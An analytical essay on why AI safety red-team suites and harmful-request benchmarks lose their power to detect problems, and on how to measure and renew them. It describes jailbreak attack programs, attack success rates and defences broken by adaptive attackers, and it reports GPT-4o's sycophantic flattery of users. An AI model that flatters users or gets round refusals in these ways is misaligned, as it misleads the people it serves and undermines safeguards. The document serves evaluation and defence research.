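The average rose by more than four points from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and then stopped rising. OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 on par with GPT-5.4 because most of the drops in score are not statistically significant. OpenAI traced the low score on hate to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow, so GPT-5.5 may have lost points for handling those conversations correctly.

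This set was clearly not saturated in April 2026. OpenAI was still using it that September, when the company reported that GPT-6 Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations. By then OpenAI had changed the main measure to a "safe completion rate", which also covers the model's actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, still have a section on challenging prompts.

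### Reading the series

A series like this can show when a test stopped distinguishing between models and how long the developer took to replace it, but it is much worse at showing why scores rose. If OpenAI had trained its models on close copies of the Production Benchmarks, their scores should have kept climbing, as they did on the older tests. They did not climb after GPT-5.2, which is some evidence against heavy fitting to these benchmarks. But OpenAI may also have replaced easy conversations with harder ones, which could have kept the average level while the models improved.

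OpenAI also acts on the results. After scores for threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation fell in 2025, it promised improvements aimed particularly at those two categories, so later scores in them are a less independent check.

OpenAI warns that its policies, judges and datasets change, and that scores from older cards are generally not comparable with new ones. Scores can be compared directly only across the columns of a single table, because OpenAI lists current versions of the older models there.

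*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's November system card, discusses the finding that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Zvi Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and the challenge to grow, and therefore interprets similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground. This interpretation depends on those expectations, which the scores alone can neither confirm nor refute.

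Developers can make the series more informative by disclosing how each test relates to training. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the system card to explain which alignment tests it had constructed after training, and how its honeypot test relates to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. It added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Half of OpenAI's stored jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that had not produced any training data. GPT-6 Astra also improved against adaptive attackers quite different from those in training, which is better evidence of general robustness than a rising score on familiar prompts.

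### Why a test built from failures flatters the next model

The way OpenAI builds its harder sets creates another difficulty. Suppose a developer has a model answer 10,000 conversations once each. The model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply in each of 9,000 conversations and a 20% chance in each of the other 1,000, its weak spots. It will fail about 90 of the ordinary conversations and 200 of the weak spots, and the developer builds a test from these 290 conversations.

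The model failed every conversation in the test when the developer collected them. If the same model answers them again, its expected failure rate is only

(90 × 0.01 + 200 × 0.20) / 290 ≈ 14%.

The share of safe replies has risen from zero to 86%, although the model has not changed. Many of the original failures were partly due to chance and so were unlikely to recur, an effect called regression to the mean. If p is the chance of failure on a conversation and E[ ] is the average over all conversations, the expected failure rate when the failed conversations are run again is E[p²]/E[p].

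A developer can avoid this error by rerunning the old model and comparing the successor with the new result, but a second bias remains because the test was built from the old model's failures. Suppose the successor has the same overall failure rate, 2.9%, but its 1,000 weak spots are scattered at random. It will fail about 2.9% of the test while the old model fails 14%, so it will look five times as safe. A test built from the successor's failures would favour the old model by just as much.

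Real successors share many weaknesses with their predecessors, so the bias will usually be smaller. OpenAI acknowledges the bias in the stored jailbreaks it used for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-Red and other attackers generated those jailbreaks to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected. The bias can still be large. In Mitra's tests of Gemma models, attacks evolved against one generation rarely worked on any other, including older ones.

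The Production Benchmarks come from the failures of several models, which should reduce the bias. That bias would matter most when OpenAI compares one of those models with its first successor. If the cases came from models older than both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, both could benefit. If OpenAI had added GPT-5.4's failures to the set, GPT-5.5 should have gained an advantage over GPT-5.4, but its average was lower.

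For the same reason, a drop in score on such a test is more convincing than a rise. If the 2025 version of the Production Benchmarks came from older models' failures, that selection favoured gpt-5-main over GPT-4o. Even so, gpt-5-main did significantly worse in two categories.

A new test built from the failures a judge flags will also include the judge's mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful, and the judge flags 90 of them but also 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 harmful replies and 99 harmless ones, so more than half the new test will be false alarms unless people check it. The translation requests in OpenAI's hate category show that items with a wrong verdict can remain in a real benchmark.

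Scores on a test of hard cases do not show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the harassment conversations in the Production Benchmarks. When OpenAI had the model answer a broad sample of recent real conversations, it estimated that 0.056% of the model's turns might break the harassment policy, about one three-hundredth of the benchmark rate. OpenAI calls this method experimental and sometimes significantly biased, but such errors would not explain such a large difference.

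### Anthropic's harmful-request tests

Anthropic's record is similar to OpenAI's early one. Its system cards report how often a model responds harmlessly to single requests that violate Anthropic's usage policy. The rate for its leading models rose from just over 98% for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to more than 99% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Scores that high leave room for improvement on only a small share of requests. Anthropic introduced a harder test set with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

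These dates are about nine months apart, roughly the time OpenAI took with its standard set. We can't tell from the near-perfect scores why they rose in either case, but Anthropic's honeypot experiments give reason to suspect that fitting to the test played some part.

By June 2026 the tests were again detecting problems. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 generally performed like earlier models on requests related to its usage policy, but handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its own chat app, claude.ai, gives the model, and planned to address them in training for later models.

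That solution is quick, but it changes the app, not the model. A company that builds its own product on Claude writes its own system prompt, so its users may still encounter the original weakness. A gate therefore needs to specify which version it covers. If Anthropic repeats the test with the new prompt, a pass applies to claude.ai, while a test without that prompt shows what other companies receive.

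### What outsiders measured

Outside tests offer a partial check on developers' own tests. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* evaluated seven models in January 2026, using text, images or both. In attacks on models that read both images and text, GPT-5.2 responded safely 97.24% of the time, according to the project's web page. On one set of these attacks, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL responded safely only about 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro had met Google's launch thresholds for child safety two months earlier, but that result isn't evidence about other kinds of harm.

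Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that a single jailbreak attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers are less likely to have trained on them. Even a 1.4% chance per attempt is a concern when an attacker can keep trying.

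Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a broader safety index on 1 December. The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether models still refuse under common attack techniques. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as child abuse and help with weapons of mass destruction, and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias. Each model gets one score for refusing harmful requests and another for answering harmless ones of the same type. The index averages the two so that a model cannot get a top score by refusing everything, but it gives refusals more weight.

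A combined score like this can help a buyer, but it makes a poor release gate. Suppose refusals of harmful requests count for two thirds of the total. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 92.7. A model that refuses 91% and answers 96% gets the same score, even though it complies with nine times as many harmful requests.

The index also measures something different from OpenAI's system cards. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, where additional filters may block a request, and runs open models itself without separate safety classifiers. OpenAI runs its Production Benchmarks and jailbreak tests on the model alone. A closed model could therefore do well on the index and badly in its own system card without either result being wrong. Since four of the five evaluations are public, developers can also tune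 against most of the index.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One of its tests asks the model for help in evading screening. With OpenAI's biological filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused these requests, although similar early versions of GPT-6 Astra had refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November.

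SecureBio's test caught a weakness in a new model that its predecessor didn't have, which is what a stored suite does best. The perfect score afterwards is weaker evidence, because OpenAI knew which test the model had failed. The finished product also had a second layer of protection, because every version with the full safeguards refused the task throughout the assessment.

OpenAI itself saw GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol become less resistant to jailbreaks, and it then adjusted how readily they refuse high-risk requests, according to a statement quoted by Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz describes the decline as only partly repaired. OpenAI also keeps jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and checks that new models still resist them, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra.

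### Failures after release

It is hard to find a clear public case of a model failing in use after its developers tuned it to pass a relevant suite. Outsiders rarely see both the test items and the training data, so they usually cannot tell whether a test should have caught the failure. The best-documented withdrawal of a model had a different cause.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The following month the company explained that its stored tests and small user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave the good scores more weight than the testers' doubts. It had no release test for sycophancy, so this case shows a gap in the suite's coverage rather than a test that had lost its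 validity.

For GPT-5, OpenAI then scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of similar messages, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. Because the training conversations resembled the test messages, this improvement could have been specific to the test.

In this case the improvement carried over to real use. In early trials, sycophancy in a random sample of replies was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users than with GPT-4o. These figures are preliminary, and ordinary users do not try to elicit flattery the way attackers try to get past a model's refusals. Still, they show that a measure can remain useful after a model is trained on it, at least when the training conversations resemble real use.

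## Measuring the loss of coverage and renewing the suite

OpenAI's models scored near the maximum on its standard set of harmful requests for at least eleven months before the company planned to retire the set. A developer can notice such a problem sooner by testing the suite as well as the model. The procedure below uses four measures. Researchers have tried each in some form, but apparently nobody has applied all four to one red-team suite, so the combination is a proposal.

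### One suite through three releases

Suppose a developer runs the hypothetical 500-prompt suite, with its limit of five failures, on three successive releases. After each release, engineers read the failures and fix them, but they never change the suite.

| | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on the 500 old prompts | 3 (0.6%) | 2 (0.4%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Failures on 500 matched new prompts | 4 (0.8%) | 5 (1.0%) | 12 (2.4%) |
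| Gap in percentage points | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Seeded defects the suite detects | 17 of 20 (0.85) | not measured | 11 of 20 (0.55) |
| Known techniques in the suite | 48 of 67 (72%) | 48 of 73 (66%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Estimated share of successful attacks that use an unseen technique | 4/110 (3.6%) | 6/115 (5.2%) | 9/120 (7.5%) |

On the old prompts, the model improves with every release, while all the other measures get worse.

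For each release, the developer writes 500 new prompts using the same method as for the old ones, checks on an older model that both sets are equally hard, and withholds the new prompts from the engineers until the release test. At release 3, the model fails 12 new prompts and one old one. If failures were equally likely in both sets, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 300 trials. The split at release 2 could easily be due to chance.

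The uncertainty in even the larger gap depends on how the developer wrote the prompts. If all 1,000 are independent, a 95% interval for the gap is 2.2 ± 1.4 points. With 25 versions of each template and a correlation of 0.1 between versions, the interval widens to ± 2.6 and includes zero. With five versions of each template, it is ± 1.7. Adding templates therefore narrows the interval more than adding versions of existing ones. Researchers have made comparisons like this successfully on capability tests, but for safety prompts they have mostly had to use poorly matched sets.

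The mutation score, the share of seeded defects that make a variant fail the gate, is still only a proposal for red-team suites. The developer has to update the list of defects as the product changes. Suppose release 3 can read images and use tools, so the developer keeps 12 of the original 20 defects and replaces the other eight with weaknesses in the new features. The suite detected ten of the 12 at release 1 and nine at release 3. It had detected seven of the eight dropped defects, but it detects only two of their replacements. Total detections therefore fall from 17 to 11. Five of the six lost detections come from the change in the list, and one comes from a defect that the suite used to catch.

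To measure technique coverage, the developer needs a list of techniques from outside the company. One such list is Timm and colleagues' catalogue of 67 jailbreak components, which they plan to revise as attacks develop. It has 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as a false claim of authority, 17 ways of encoding or converting the text, and six follow-up messages. The invented suite uses 48 of the 67, and its coverage falls only because the list grows. The developer should count a component only if a prompt using it breaks some weakly protected model, so that prompts too clumsy to break anything don't raise the score.

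Attackers also combine components, and Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million valid variants. Even pairs are hard to cover. 67 components form about 2,000 usable pairs, so 500 prompts with two components each can include at most a quarter of them.

### Why two scores do not make a half-life

The fall in the mutation score invites a forecast. If the score S decays exponentially, S(t) = S(0) × 2^(−t/h), where t counts releases and h is the half-life. Going from 0.85 to 0.55 in two releases gives

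h = 2 × ln 2 / ln(0.85/0.55) ≈ 3.2 releases.

But an exponential curve and a straight line can both fit any two falling scores. If the decline is linear, the suite's score falls by 0.15 per release, and the suite detects nothing by the sixth release after the first. A score for release 2 would hardly have helped distinguish the two, since the curve predicts 0.68 and the line 0.70, a difference of less than one defect in 20. The forecasts differ clearly only about five releases after the first, when the curve predicts 0.29 and the line 0.10.

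If we treat the defects as random samples, the 95% interval for the half-life runs from 1.6 releases to no decay. The estimate also depends on which defects the developer chose. On the 12 defects that appear in both lists, the score fell only from 10/12 to 9/12, which gives a half-life of about 13 releases. A developer who had replaced 12 defects instead of eight would probably have found a much shorter half-life.

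A credible estimate of a suite's half-life would require many defects, many releases, and a record of when the suite first missed each defect. A method for this kind of estimate has been used in computer security. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) covers nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that flag suspicious events in computer logs. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion so that the rule ignores events of that kind. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimated that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The result measures how long a gap persists rather than how fast detection declines, but the same method could be used to follow seeded defects from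 release to release.

### Estimating the attacks nobody has seen

A list of techniques cannot include the ones that nobody has found. The last row of the table estimates how much they matter. At release 3 a red team records 120 successful attacks and sorts them by technique. Nine techniques appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next successful attack uses a technique not yet seen is

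techniques seen once / successful attacks observed = 9/120 = 7.5%.

To see why, we can remove each of the 120 attacks in turn and check whether its technique appears among the other 119. For nine attacks it doesn't, so each would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 119. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised the estimate while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

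The 7.5% is a share of attacks, not of techniques. A related formula, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen techniques from the numbers seen exactly once and exactly twice. If the red team has found 31 techniques, nine of them once and five twice, the estimate is (119/120) × 9² / (2 × 5), or about eight more. The team would then have seen about 79% of the techniques, and those it had seen would account for 92.5% of successful attacks. With counts this small, an approximate 95% interval for the 7.5% runs from about 0.5% to 14.5%, so the rise since release 1 could be due to chance.

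Ecologists use these formulas to estimate how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought them into software testing by treating each distinct path through a program as a species. It applied them to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In one run on an image-processing library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once. The chance that the next input would find a new path was therefore about seven in a million (447 divided by 63.6 million). That is also an upper limit on the chance of a new crash, since an input that exposes an unseen crash must be new in some way. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that seeded faults, or mutants, can also be treated as species, in which case the formulas estimate how many of them a testing method could ever detect.

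Estimates of the total are less reliable. After 12 hours, Chao1 put the fuzzer's coverage at 77.6% of the paths it could reach. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. Measured against that later total, its coverage at 12 hours was about 91%.

All these formulas assume that each observation is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Attackers break this assumption because they learn. Most modern fuzzers also break it, because they build new inputs from earlier ones that proved interesting. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates substantially understate the true risk for such fuzzers, and that an engineer might have to test orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

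A more obvious problem in red teaming is that attackers repeat what works. RL-Hammer, the trained attacker that settled on two templates, could produce 120 successes in which every technique appears more than once. The estimate would then be zero only because the attacker had stopped exploring. Human attackers also repeat themselves. Gray Swan lists 157,308 successful attacks by 1,179 people on its public contest page, an average of 133 each.

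The estimate can also be too high, because one input may reveal many new things at once. In an example from Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025), the hundredth input enters an unexplored part of a program and raises the number of elements seen only once from 4 to 1,021. The usual formula divides that number by the 100 inputs and gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one such element, which gives 3/100. In tests on real programs, their estimator had about a fifth of the usual formula's error.

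It would therefore probably be better for the developer to count the people who made the 120 attacks, rather than the attacks themselves, and see how many found a technique that nobody else did. If six of 40 red-teamers did, the chance that another recruit from the same source would find something new is about 15%. Counting people removes the effect of repetition, as long as they work separately. But the estimate applies only to one group of attackers, one model and one period. It cannot predict what happens when a new technique spreads online or the product gains a new feature, so a low figure is a poor reason to stop looking.

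The red-teaming paper *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses a simpler statistic, the survival curve, borrowed from medicine. The curve shows what share of harmful requests an agent still resists after each additional attack strategy. If it is still falling when the budget runs out, the test ended too early.

### Separate jobs for old and new prompts

Once the measures show a problem, the developer needs new prompts but should keep the old ones. The 500 original prompts can serve as a regression suite, which checks that a change has not undone an earlier fix. OpenAI and SecureBio already use stored tests this way.

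The gate itself needs prompts that the developer has not used. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes two arrangements modelled on school examinations. Either the organisers replace a fixed fraction of the questions in each round, or they use every question once and then discard it. The difference matters a great deal for a gate. At release 3, the model fails 0.2% of old prompts and 2.4% of new ones. If the developer had replaced only a fifth of the suite, the expected ASR would have been

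0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 2.4% = 0.64%,

and the model would usually have passed. On 500 new prompts it failed clearly. Rotation saves work, but the developer should report new and old prompts separately and apply the limit to the new ones.

*LLM Olympiad* (2026) uses sealed questions, requires developers to commit to a fixed version of the model before the examination, and requires the organisers to publish the questions afterwards. The commitment prevents a developer from entering many versions and reporting the luckiest. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) cites a leading laboratory that tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published the top scorer.

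A developer with several candidate models should therefore see as little as possible from the sealed set before choosing one, ideally only a pass or fail. The Ladder and the reusable holdout limit feedback for the same reason. But engineers need to know what failed in order to fix it. Using each batch for only one decision meets both needs, because the testers can hand over every failed prompt afterward and move the whole batch to the regression suite. If the model fails, its repaired version needs a new batch.

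Real incidents are the best source of new prompts because they show what attackers do. A prompt copied from an incident goes out of date as soon as the developer fixes the flaw, so testers could write 20 different attacks that use the same mechanism, give ten to the engineers and keep the other ten secret. If the repaired model resists only the ten that the engineers saw, the repair is too narrow. This split is a proposal, though it follows the same logic as Kaggle's public and private test sets.

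A team may also drop a prompt from its suite because it is ambiguous or keeps triggering false alarms. The history of SigmaHQ, a collection of rules for detecting attacks, suggests that such cuts are rarely undone. Its maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. A quarter of the attack techniques in the collection had only one rule to detect them, yet exclusions on those rules lasted about as long as exclusions on other rules. A red-team suite's owners could avoid losing coverage this way by recording why they removed each prompt and checking whether another prompt still covers the same technique.

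### Keeping scores comparable

Scores on a new set of prompts are not directly comparable with scores on the old one. When the ASR rises from 0.2% on the old edition to 2.4% on the new one, a reader cannot tell whether the model became worse or the test became harder. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. They suggest keeping a stable core of tasks for long-term comparison and adding a live set drawn from recent attacks.

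Statistical offices link one basket to the next by pricing both over the same period. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) proposes the same for capability benchmarks, with a 90-day overlap. For the invented suite, the developer would run release 3 on both editions and release 4 only on the new one. If release 3 fails 12 new prompts and release 4 fails six, the linked series falls by half. Because these counts are small, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about four fifths to a rise of a third, and such errors accumulate with each new link.

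School examinations use common questions instead. Under item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised tests, the probability that a model resists a prompt could be

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's resistance, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. Prompts that appear in both editions put all the others on one scale of difficulty.

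This has a flaw for red-team suites, because a common prompt has to appear at least twice and so cannot be single-use. If engineers have trained the model on the common prompts, it will do better on those than on the new ones. The formula will then treat the new prompts as harder and raise the model's score to compensate, so the old inflation persists in the new edition.

Old models are a safer way to link scores across editions of the suite than old prompts. The developer can keep the weights of releases 1 and 2 and run both models on every new edition, because neither can have been trained on the new prompts. Outside testers can do the same with open models, but they lose access to a closed model when its owner withdraws it. The method works only if the new prompts do not come from one release's failures, which would make that release look worse than it is.

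### Jailbreak Distillation

Renewing the suite would be much easier if a program could write each new edition. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that turns existing attack methods into a fixed test.

1. Start with a list of plain harmful goals. Zhang and colleagues used 200 from HarmBench.
2. Run existing attack programs on a few small "development models", and collect all the prompts they write. One of the programs rewrites each request with persuasion techniques, for instance, and another tries many branches of an attack and cuts off the weak ones.
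3. Try every prompt on all the development models.
4. Keep the best 500 as the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues used four open models with seven to nine billion parameters as development models. They made one benchmark of single messages and another of longer conversations, each from four attack programs.

They judge a safety benchmark by three criteria. It is effective if the share of its prompts that succeed (ASR) is high on average across many models. It has good separability if it distinguishes between models, measured as the share of model pairs whose 95% intervals do not overlap. It is diverse if it covers most of the harmful goals and succeeds on many different ones. They define a benchmark's versatility as the share of goals on which at least one prompt breaks a given model, averaged over models.

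The results below are for single messages, on ten models that played no part in building the benchmark.

| Test set | Effectiveness (%) | Separability (%) | Versatility (%) | Goals included (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests, unchanged | 18.4 | 75.6 | 18.4 | 100 |
| WildJailbreaks, an existing collection | 63.2 | 86.7 | 63.2 | 100 |
| Prompts from the best single attack program | 69.9 | 77.8 | 76.2 | 98.5 |
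| Distilled, prompts chosen at random | 53.1 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 95 |
| Distilled, prompts that broke most development models | 81.8 | 71.1 | 66.9 | 77.5 |
| Distilled, best prompts for each goal in turn | 73.3 | 84.4 | 85.4 | 100 |
| Distilled, a combination of the last two rules | 80.3 | 75.6 | 81.0 | 100 |

Most of the gain comes from the selection step, since random prompts from the same pool did no better than the individual attack programs. The most effective benchmark is also the worst at separating models, because a prompt that breaks nearly every model cannot show which is safer. But these differences in separation are small. Ten models form 45 pairs, so the gap between 84.4% and 86.7% is one pair.

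A wider test covered 13 outside models, including newer, larger and commercial ones, and ten had a higher ASR than the development models' average. Zhang and colleagues write that every outside model exceeded 60%, but one of their tables gives 7% for a version of Llama 3. That version uses Circuit Breakers, a defence that adaptive attackers later broke in 100% of cases. A distilled benchmark is still a static test, and this model would have done far better on it than against a determined attacker.

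In the most useful experiment for renewal, the researchers built a second benchmark without any prompts from the first. The two benchmarks ranked ten models almost identically, with only four of the 45 pairs in a different order. When the researchers left out all the development models from one family, the attack success rate for related models outside the development set changed by less than two points, so the benchmark does not seem to be unusually hard for models related to those used to build it.

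These results show that a program can replace all the prompts and keep roughly the same ranking, but a gate depends on the score itself. Zhang and colleagues also did not test whether renewal defeats tuning, which would require training a model on one edition and testing it on the next. Both editions came from the same goals and attack programs, so a model that learned the style of the first might also do well on the second. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding new attacks and development models as they appear, and do not consider the method a replacement for red teaming.

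### How two organisations renew their tests

Gray Swan keeps its test items private and gets new attacks, which developers have not yet trained on, from public contests. Contestants attack models without knowing which model is which. Between September 2024 and December 2026, Gray Swan ran 19 contests, with 147 models and 8.5 million conversations, and paid more than $1 million in prizes. In the contest that ended on 27 November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

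Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in training. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers developers a continuous stream of adversarial findings for guardrails and post-training, as well as independent evaluations to cite in their model cards. Both services are useful, but a developer's evaluation should not count attacks that the developer has received for training, or close variants of them.

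MLCommons has the most detailed public plan for renewal. In April, MLCommons (2026) described a "Continuous Prompt Stewardship System" that would replace AILuminate's prompts when measurements show a need rather than on a fixed schedule. Signs that prompts need replacing would include scores near the ceiling, results that no longer distinguish between models, and results that have become correlated across prompts. Whenever prompts are added or removed, the system would check the balance of hazards, difficulty and language and order new prompts to fill any gaps. It would also send ambiguous cases to human reviewers and record who wrote each prompt and why. MLCommons was still building the first parts of the system during 2026.

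Its measurements draw on item response theory, which is better suited to comparing models than to gating releases. In the formula above, the information that a prompt gives about a model's resistance is proportional to P(1 − P). A prompt that the model resists 99% of the time gives about a twenty-fifth as much information as one that it resists half the time. By this measure, a prompt that every model resists should be removed, even if it covers a dangerous technique that might work on a later model. A gate needs to keep some prompts of this kind, at least in its regression suite.

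Capability tests have a similar problem with fixed triggers for renewal. *AITG* would retire a benchmark once the five leading models average more than 90%. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates developers and test-makers, adding a new benchmark every four rounds, or sooner if the best score stalls. A refusal test with a 99% pass mark would meet *AITG*'s 90% trigger as soon as models began to pass it.

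Some evidence suggests that AILuminate takes more precautions than most benchmarks. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and scores 26 benchmarks on their defences. MLCommons reports that AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity, against a median of 5. But the score is based on precautions, not on measured durability. For example, McGregor and colleagues rate the harm from letting developers run a test without limit at 0.8 and judge that restricting runs makes that harm 70% less likely, so a benchmark that restricts runs earns 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.6 points. These figures are expert estimates, and when five reviewers separately scored one benchmark, all five agreed on only 117 of 196 possible precautions.

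Developers can also take an online practice test that, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, very closely approximates the official AILuminate test. It uses the private judge and a random half of the full prompt set, and developers may use the results internally. Each run helps them prepare but also gives them a score to tune against, so the published result should include the number of practice runs.

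### Secrecy, leaks and cost

Private prompts are hard for outsiders to check. Outsiders could find near-duplicates in AdvBench and harmless questions among supposedly harmful ones because those prompts were public. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that test-makers should release items and each model's responses by default, where law and ethics allow, so that others can find redundant or faulty items and check what a test measures.

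In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps test content private and makes the design public. The College Board does this with the SAT, the American university admission test. It keeps current questions secret but publishes its specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST similarly tests face recognition with hidden images but publishes its protocols and results. MLCommons also intends to publish its methods and keep its prompts private. Publishing old batches of prompts, as *LLM Olympiad* proposes, would let outsiders check the prompts themselves, though only after they had been used. Prompts that reveal a working way to make a weapon should stay private even after use.

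Developers can see test prompts even if the prompts are never published online. Truong and colleagues point out that a tester has to send a commercial model's owner the full text of every prompt, whereas a person taking the SAT remembers only a little of the test. The owner may log the prompts, and the logs may end up in training data. MLCommons has agreements with providers so that their abuse filters do not block its prompts, but these agreements also let providers recognise the test traffic. *Double Blind Evals* warns that prompts may still leak by accident even with a contract and a promise not to log them.

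In August 2026, Google tried a technical way to keep test prompts hidden from a model's developer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model with MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and two other organisations. The model's weights and the test prompts were loaded into an enclave, a part of a computer that encryption shields from both sides, so Google could not see the prompts and the testers could not see the weights. The pilot used one of Google's smaller models. It ran on Google's own cloud, so testers have to trust the cryptographic evidence that the enclave worked as intended. The method protects the prompts but does not stop a developer from choosing a checkpoint by its score.

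Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that if the model writing a test shares biases with the model taking it, the test may concentrate on a narrow set of weaknesses. Requiring the search to produce varied prompts partly addresses this. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) required their attack generator to reach a minimum level of variety and to find weaknesses in all six of their categories. With equal numbers of queries to GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the generator found 47 confirmed weaknesses, against 12 for human experts and 23 for an earlier program. When they removed the variety requirement, the prompts fell into a few templates. Comparing equal numbers of queries favours a program, however, because people think longer between attempts. A program can also search only the categories its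 designers gave it, so some prompts should still come from people and from other companies' models.

All of this costs money. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models a benchmark's validity as something that depreciates and needs investment, and argues that the scarce resource is expert labour. If the half-life of 3.2 releases were right, the invented suite would lose about a fifth of its detecting power with each release. To keep it at 0.85, the developer would need new prompts for three or four more of the 20 defects each time. Gray Swan's prizes alone have averaged more than $50,000 per contest. Programs such as Jailbreak Distillation can reduce the cost of writing prompts, but people still have to check the prompts and decide what the test should cover.

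### When a pass should stop counting

A sealed batch is too expensive to use on every minor update, so a developer will sometimes rely on the old suite. The mutation score can help the developer judge how long that is reasonable. Suppose a sound model passes 99% of the time and the suite detects 85% of defective variants, a mutation score of 0.85. The other 15% pass, so a sound model is 6.6 times as likely to pass as a defective one (0.99/0.15). At a score of 0.55, it is only 2.2 times as likely. If the developer initially put the chance of such a defect at 20%, a pass lowers it to about 4% with a score of 0.85 and 10% with a score of 0.55.

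A workable rule would be to stop counting a pass on the old suite as evidence of safety as soon as one of these things happens:

- the model fails the same gate on matched prompts that its developer has not seen;
- the mutation score on a refreshed list falls below two thirds, which makes a pass less than three times as likely from a sound model as from a defective one;
- someone trains the model on the suite's prompts or close copies of them.

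A pass should also never count as evidence about a technique that the suite does not include. Technique coverage shows where to look for new prompts, and the Good–Turing estimate shows whether to keep looking. Neither measures how a model responds, so the rule sets no limit for either. In the example, the suite stops counting at release 3 on both measured grounds. If the engineers trained the model on the failed prompts themselves after release 1, the suite should have stopped counting then.

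The rule is a proposal, and its threshold of two thirds is a judgement. With only 20 seeded defects, the 95% intervals for both 0.85 and 0.55 include two thirds, so a developer would need more than that to apply the rule with confidence. The calculation also assumes that real defects resemble the seeded ones. Above all, no published study shows that models cause more harm after passing a suite that breaks this rule than after passing one that meets it. Large developers could use their existing records to check this, by applying the rule to past releases and comparing the results with the incidents that followed.
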